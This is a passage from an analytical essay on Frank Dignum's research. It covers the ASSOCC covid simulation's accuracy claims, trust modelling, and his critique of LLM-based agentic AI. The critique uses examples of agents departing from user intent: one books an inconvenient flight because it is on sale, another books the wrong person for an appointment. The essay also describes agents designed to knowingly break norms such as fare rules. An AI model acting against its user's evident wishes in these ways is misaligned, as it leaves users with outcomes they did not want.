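In March 2020, Umeå University's *New tool exploring different paths the corona pandemic may take* stated that ASSOCC "does not make predictions" but helps people explore possible developments. The team's May 2020 paper gave a political reason for avoiding detailed predictions: politicians should not be able to blame a model for their own choices. A year later Dignum made the much stronger claim, quoted in Skeidsvoll's *New simulation tool for covid-19 beats epidemiological models* (2021), that in every scenario the tool had been "more accurate than other models used today".

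To support that claim, the team would need forecasts made before the event, rival forecasts of the same quantity, and a measure of each one's error. Skeidsvoll's article has none of these. The book's best example is the app. Dutch figures from the winter of 2020–21 show very few positive tests following an app warning, and the team writes that it was "basically right". But the team declines to make this a scientific claim, because the figures also depend on how many people used the app and what other measures were in force. That caution is justified, since a count of positive tests does not show how many infections the warnings prevented. The book also cites a curfew scenario that the team ran within two days for a Dutch client in early 2021, which suggested that a curfew would reduce infections but not prevent a new wave once it ended.

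The ASSOCC team compared its model in detail with a leading epidemiological model from Oxford. ASSOCC's disease model came from the Oxford one, so some agreement on how the disease spreads was built in, and a comparison between two models cannot show which is closer to reality. No outside group appears to have tested ASSOCC against the course of the pandemic. Kammler and colleagues acknowledged that they had calibrated the model with social and economic data but had not calibrated its mechanisms or how these interact.

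Other pandemic models had similar weaknesses. *Agent-Based Social Simulation of the Covid-19 Pandemic*, a systematic review, found shortcomings in validation and documentation, and a gap between what policy makers needed and what the models contained. *Validity and usefulness of COVID-19 models* (2020) found that models behind government decisions in Britain, the United States and Austria lacked thorough validation. The philosopher Igor Douven notes that few agent-based models of the pandemic are available for philosophers to inspect or experiment with.

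There is also no good evidence that a government acted on ASSOCC's results. In spring 2020 Dignum told Delta that he had "concrete contacts" with advisory groups to the British, Swedish and Italian governments. According to the book, the team never sat on a government advisory committee because it was new to the field. The book also claims that the team played a major role in public debates in several European countries and indirectly influenced decisions. The first claim is plausible, given the press coverage, but the second is hard to check.

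Dignum later took a position between his two earlier ones. In *Should we make predictions based on social simulations?*, Dignum (2023) argues that a model of behaviour needs to be right only in the respects that matter for the question. On this view, ASSOCC could predict whether a new restriction would make infections rise or fall relative to doing nothing, without predicting how many there would be. This claim is easier to defend than the one from 2021, but the modeller must still know beforehand which aspects matter, and the difference must be large enough to stand out from the variation between runs. The school scenario did not produce such a difference.

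### Larger societies and other minds

The team planned to rebuild ASSOCC for high-performance computers so that it could simulate many more people, but no results from such a version seem to have appeared. More recent work has dealt with the intended users of these simulations. Kammler, Dignum and Wijermans (2024), in *Towards a Social Simulation Interaction Tool for Policy Makers*, studied how non-experts analyse norms in a simulation. Participants could not work out in the abstract, before a run, where norms might conflict. This is a problem for a tool that Dignum justified by the insight it gives decision makers. The paper sets out requirements for software that would help users understand conflicts after they happen, and calls for research on how to help them earlier. Nordin (2025), in *Social simulations will assist in the policymaking process*, reports that Kammler made the subject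 part of his doctoral work at Umeå.

Dignum's work on theory of mind returns to the care robot's situation, in which one program deals with one person. In *TOMA*, Erdogan, Dignum and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that an agent cannot track everything another person believes. People get round this with summary judgements such as trust. They trust a colleague who seems able, reliable and committed, and stop checking each point. A role can be enough, as when a patient trusts a doctor from a reputable hospital without having met them. The paper gives rules by which an agent can form and revise such judgements, stated in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief.

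Its main example is a software doctor and a human doctor who disagree about a diagnosis. The human relies on the interview and physical examination and wants to discount the test results, which point to another disease. The software can insist, give way because time is short, question the quality of a result or consult another doctor. The sensible choice depends partly on how much the software trusts the human and how much it thinks she trusts it. If it concludes that she does not trust it enough to leave tasks to it, it can first try to earn that trust.

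Erdogan and colleagues concede that such shortcuts can oversimplify, and can lag behind when a situation changes fast and accuracy is critical, as may happen in a hospital. They prefer shortcuts to more exact probabilistic methods because shortcuts need less data and are easier to explain. They demonstrate the method on medical examples, so it is not yet clear whether it would help real doctors. *Computational Theory of Mind for Effective Hybrid Intelligence* (2026), a Utrecht doctoral thesis that Dignum co-supervised, covers the same subject.

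## What does he say about today's AI?

In August 2020 Dignum told WASP that the focus on deep learning was "not the whole solution". He predicted that in ten years people would wonder why it had taken so long to look at "this social thing". Most of today's AI comes from deep learning, in which a large neural network learns from examples and nobody writes its rules. Dignum writes goals and norms into his agents in a form that a programmer can read.

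Developers have begun to pay attention to how AI behaves socially, but they mostly try to teach social behavior to the same neural networks. The forecast could therefore come true by 2030 without much use of Dignum's own methods.

His most detailed criticism of current AI is in *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), which he wrote with Virginia Dignum. Underline (2026), a site for conference recordings, lists it as a talk at AAAI, a large AI conference, in Singapore on 20 January 2026. Agentic AI means systems that plan and act over many steps with little supervision. Most rely on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to produce text.

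### The argument for keeping explicit agents in charge

A traditional agent has only the knowledge its programmers put in, so it sometimes has no suitable action. A language model can always produce an action, but it may be harmful. Dignum and Dignum think a harmful action is usually worse than none. An agent that gets stuck can ask its user. If it does the wrong thing, other agents may act on the result, and the user may notice only many steps later and have to work out what to undo.

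They expect such mistakes because a model's past behaviour does not guarantee its future behaviour. A language model asked to book flights to a conference may choose one that arrives just before the first session and a return after the last one. The next time, it may choose a return on the morning of the last day because that flight is on sale. The user can prevent this with a more careful request, but only if they think of the problem beforehand. A BDI agent works towards an explicit goal and can stop once it has searched every route within a set corridor, so it will not book a trip from Amsterdam to Paris via Rome.

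Language models also learn from data, which may not match the world. Dignum and Dignum argue that if a billion documents stated that 2+2=5, a model would start to repeat it. On contested subjects such as climate change and vaccination, they fear that "the truth belongs to those who scream loudest". They give the example of an agent that has to make an appointment with someone who is unavailable, and books somebody else instead of trying another day.

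They also object that developers design agents individually, although many risks arise from how agents interact. For example, someone who wants to avoid a visitor might have a personal agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should answer if it can look up the time, but it should not ask the visitor and reveal who wants to know. Older agent languages had different message types for these two requests, whereas a question in ordinary English can mean either.

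They propose starting with a traditional agent and having a language model fill in specific parts, such as the practical details of a complex action. The agent then checks that the result matches the expected one. For a trip, the agent could hold the dates and limits while the model dealt with the airline's website.

Dignum and Dignum put some of the blame on their own field. They write that the agent community "has failed to communicate and leverage their own work", and that its models often lacked the flexibility and scale of current systems. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, had already complained that developers were ignoring decades of agent research and risked duplicating it. Agent researchers have an interest in saying so, and having a concept first does not show that it works in a large, open system. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes the two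 fields as influencing each other. AAMAS added a topic area for generative and agentic AI in 2026, and its organisers wrote in their introduction (IFAAMAS, 2026) that the world "has caught up with" the importance of agents.

### Which claims hold in late 2026

The point about guarantees still holds, because nobody can prove beforehand that a language model will handle a new request as it handled the last one. But a BDI agent's guarantee covers only what the program does with its information, not whether the information is true or the programmer chose a sensible corridor. An unpredictable system can also produce reliable results if something else checks them, as a proof checker does in mathematics. Dignum and Dignum rely on such checks, but they do not show that a BDI agent has to do the checking, and an ordinary program or a person might do it as well.

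Their account of how models relate to the world is only partly right. They attribute a model's good sense entirely to the sensible people who wrote most of its data, which leaves out the later stages of training, in which developers reward correct or helpful answers. A model that can run a calculation also does not have to rely on the answer found in most documents. Their worry is more justified for contested subjects, where no calculation settles the answer and much depends on which sources the developer selects. The appointment example supports a different point, because that agent had the information that the person was unavailable but misinterpreted what the user wanted.

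The claims about long tasks and memory have become outdated fastest. In November 2025 the two authors called agentic systems fragile over long tasks and their memory rudimentary. Two months later, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) described language models that combine memory, tools and feedback from their environment to pursue extended goals. As of late 2026, such agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

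Dignum and Dignum also wrote that most agentic systems treat every interaction as the first, so they cannot build up trust. An agent buying a plane ticket, for instance, should be wary of a seller with suspiciously low prices and a poor record. Agents with memory can now keep such a record, but they may not weigh it sensibly, and the paper does not test whether they do.

They called agentic AI "notoriously weak" at working out which arguments support or refute each other. That claim is hard to defend now that language models have solved famous open problems in mathematics. However, their example, whether an elderly patient should have surgery, also requires judgement about uncertain facts.

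Developers now run language-model agents in large teams, so the complaint that developers focus on single agents is out of date. It was already too sweeping in 2025, because the paper appeared in an AAAI programme on collaboration between such agents. Communication has also become less improvised. Arunkumar and colleagues describe a move to open standards such as the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools and data.

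Some of this work draws directly on agent research. The May 2026 *Programme* of EMAS, a workshop on engineering multi-agent systems, includes a study by Samuel Christie, Munindar Singh and Amit Chopra of a Google-led standard for AI agents that shop. They wrote the checkout part as a formal protocol, and their agents could interact with Google's. This supports the Dignums' view that the older field of agent research has usable results, and suggests that companies can adopt them gradually.

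Another study at the workshop is relevant to undoing mistakes. Umut Çalıkyılmaz and colleagues treat each agent's action as a transaction, a database technique in which a step either takes effect completely or not at all. They use locks to stop agents interfering with each other, and better scheduling improved performance by up to 45 per cent in the set-ups they tested. The technique suits changes to shared files better than payments or e-mails, which an agent cannot simply take back.

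Agents that belong to different people are a harder case than a team with one goal. Dignum and Dignum describe a calendar agent that offers only its owner's favourite time, to force everyone else to accept it. Requiring each agent to offer several time slots would make this harder. For deliveries, they suggest an auction in which each truck's agent calculates the cost of taking an extra package and the lowest bid wins. Such rules work whether the agent is a BDI program or a language model, so this part of their argument does not depend on explicit agents being in charge.

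### Can a model learn when to break a rule?

For Dignum and Dignum, the importance of a norm shows when people decide to break it. Nobody objects when someone breaks the speed limit to drive a partner in labour to hospital. Authority has similar limits. A boss can ask a secretary to bring coffee to a meeting, but not to the boss's home. They argue that violations are too rare and too varied for language models to learn them well, even from large amounts of data. They add that the data comes mainly from Western societies, whose values other societies do not share.

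The first part of this argument is mistaken because people don't write about things in proportion to how often they do them. Violations may be rare in daily life, but novels, court judgments and advice columns are full of them, because exceptions are worth writing about. The drive to the maternity ward, for example, is a stock scene in films. Learning from text also avoids the work of writing out every social practice by hand, which Dignum's own method still requires.

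Developers have also changed how they teach norms. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, explains why the model should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values, because more capable models need judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. Both documents give reasons for their rules, much as OMNI, the Dignums' 2005 framework, based norms on values. The statement in *Agentifying Agentic AI* that current systems do not model norms is therefore too strong, at least for these two companies' systems.

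The argument against learned norms is that they are hard to inspect. With OMNI, a designer could trace a software check back to the value it served. A language model can generate a reason for its action, but nobody can be sure that this reason produced the action. A user who wants to know why an agent broke a rule, or a regulator who wants to know whether it will do so again, has good grounds to prefer explicit norms.

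In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT refused to tell the authors a joke about fat people but told them one about tall people. The authors present this as a sign of how limited ChatGPT's manually added guard rails are. But the model may have followed a social norm better than they allow, since many people would draw the same line because fat people face far more contempt than tall people do.

Dignum and Dignum call for standard tests of cooperation and social compliance, but they report no experiment. The nearest evidence at EMAS comes from Margarita Radeva and Rafael Cardoso, who had people play a cooperative cooking game with different software partners. Their BDI agent collaborated better than agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error, and people found it more predictable. This gives some support to explicit goals, but the other agents were not language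 models, and the game involves few exceptions to social rules. A better test would give explicit, learned and combined agents the same unusual situations, drawn from several cultures, and count both the rules they wrongly broke and those they wrongly obeyed.

### An agent that may travel without a ticket

Dignum still builds explicit agents. *Engineering Norm-aware BDI Agents* (Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to get to work. It can walk, drive, use a ride-sharing service or take public transport, where passengers must have a ticket or pay a fine.

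The programmer first turns the norm into a goal with three possible plans: buy a ticket, travel without one, or do nothing because the rule does not apply, as with young children. The programmer then links this goal to the point in the journey where the agent can buy a ticket, and labels each option with relevant features, such as "fast", "sustainable", the cost of the ticket, or the likely fine and loss of reputation. When the agent runs, it chooses among the options according to its preferences.

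The agent can therefore add buying a ticket to its plan, knowingly travel without one, or decide to walk. The group compared seven earlier approaches and found none that handled all three cases and also worked with existing BDI software. In the longer workshop version, Winikoff and colleagues explain that they label the options rather than just add up costs because people who buy a ticket also value being good citizens and not having to worry about the embarrassment of getting caught.

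The method makes a violation easy to explain, but a single norm takes a lot of work because someone has to write the plans, find the right place for the link and choose the labels. Banning a state of affairs, such as being on the train without a ticket, is even harder because BDI software does not look ahead to see which actions would bring it about. The group instead forbids boarding without a ticket, which they admit is not quite the same.

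Their evaluation covers only this example and some variations on it. They leave for future work a larger system and the question of how much the extra reasoning slows it down. They also hope to automate some of the programming. Language models are an obvious candidate because they already write a great deal of code. The model would then draft the agent that later supervises it, which would reverse the usual order in *Agentifying Agentic AI*.

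In that paper, Dignum and Dignum argue for explicit agents partly on cost. They point out that using a language model can quickly come to a few hundred dollars a month, while a traditional agent costs almost nothing to run. This comparison leaves out the programmer's time, as the ticket example shows.

### Governance, climate and indigenous communities

On governance, Dignum and Dignum ask who is responsible for an agent's actions, how others can audit its decisions and when a person should step in. They also ask who defines the norms and whose objectives the system serves. They want tests that fit the EU's AI Act, the risk framework of the American standards institute NIST and the work of Britain's AI Safety Institute. They propose no new law. They don't discuss catastrophic risk or a pause in AI development, but the paper is about how to design agents, so the omission is not evidence of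 Dignum's views on either.

He also wrote an earlier article on AI governance with Kevin Baum, Joanna Bryson and others, which appeared in *Frontiers in Computer Science* in 2023 and which Umeå University lists among his publications. Like the paper with Virginia Dignum, it is a joint statement, not a personal manifesto.

In his own talks he has concentrated on what AI is for and who takes part in making it. He argued in Bergen that current machine learning does not suit problems such as climate change. This is persuasive if he means systems that learn one narrow task from past examples, but weaker against language-model agents, which can at least read research from many disciplines. Neither kind of system can calculate who should bear the costs of a climate policy.

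On 20 February 2026 he spoke at Umeå about AI and indigenous communities. In the abstract (Umeå University, *#frAIday*, 2026), he complains that most people use these communities' problems as inspiration for a use case that shows off some AI application. He asks how researchers could develop AI with a community so that the community benefits, and argues for "a new way of doing science" in this context.

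This concern applies to his own methods as much as to language models. A model trained mainly on Western text may be wrong about what a Sámi community expects, and so may a programmer in Umeå who writes the norms by hand. The advantage of explicit norms is that members of the community can read them and object if someone consults them.
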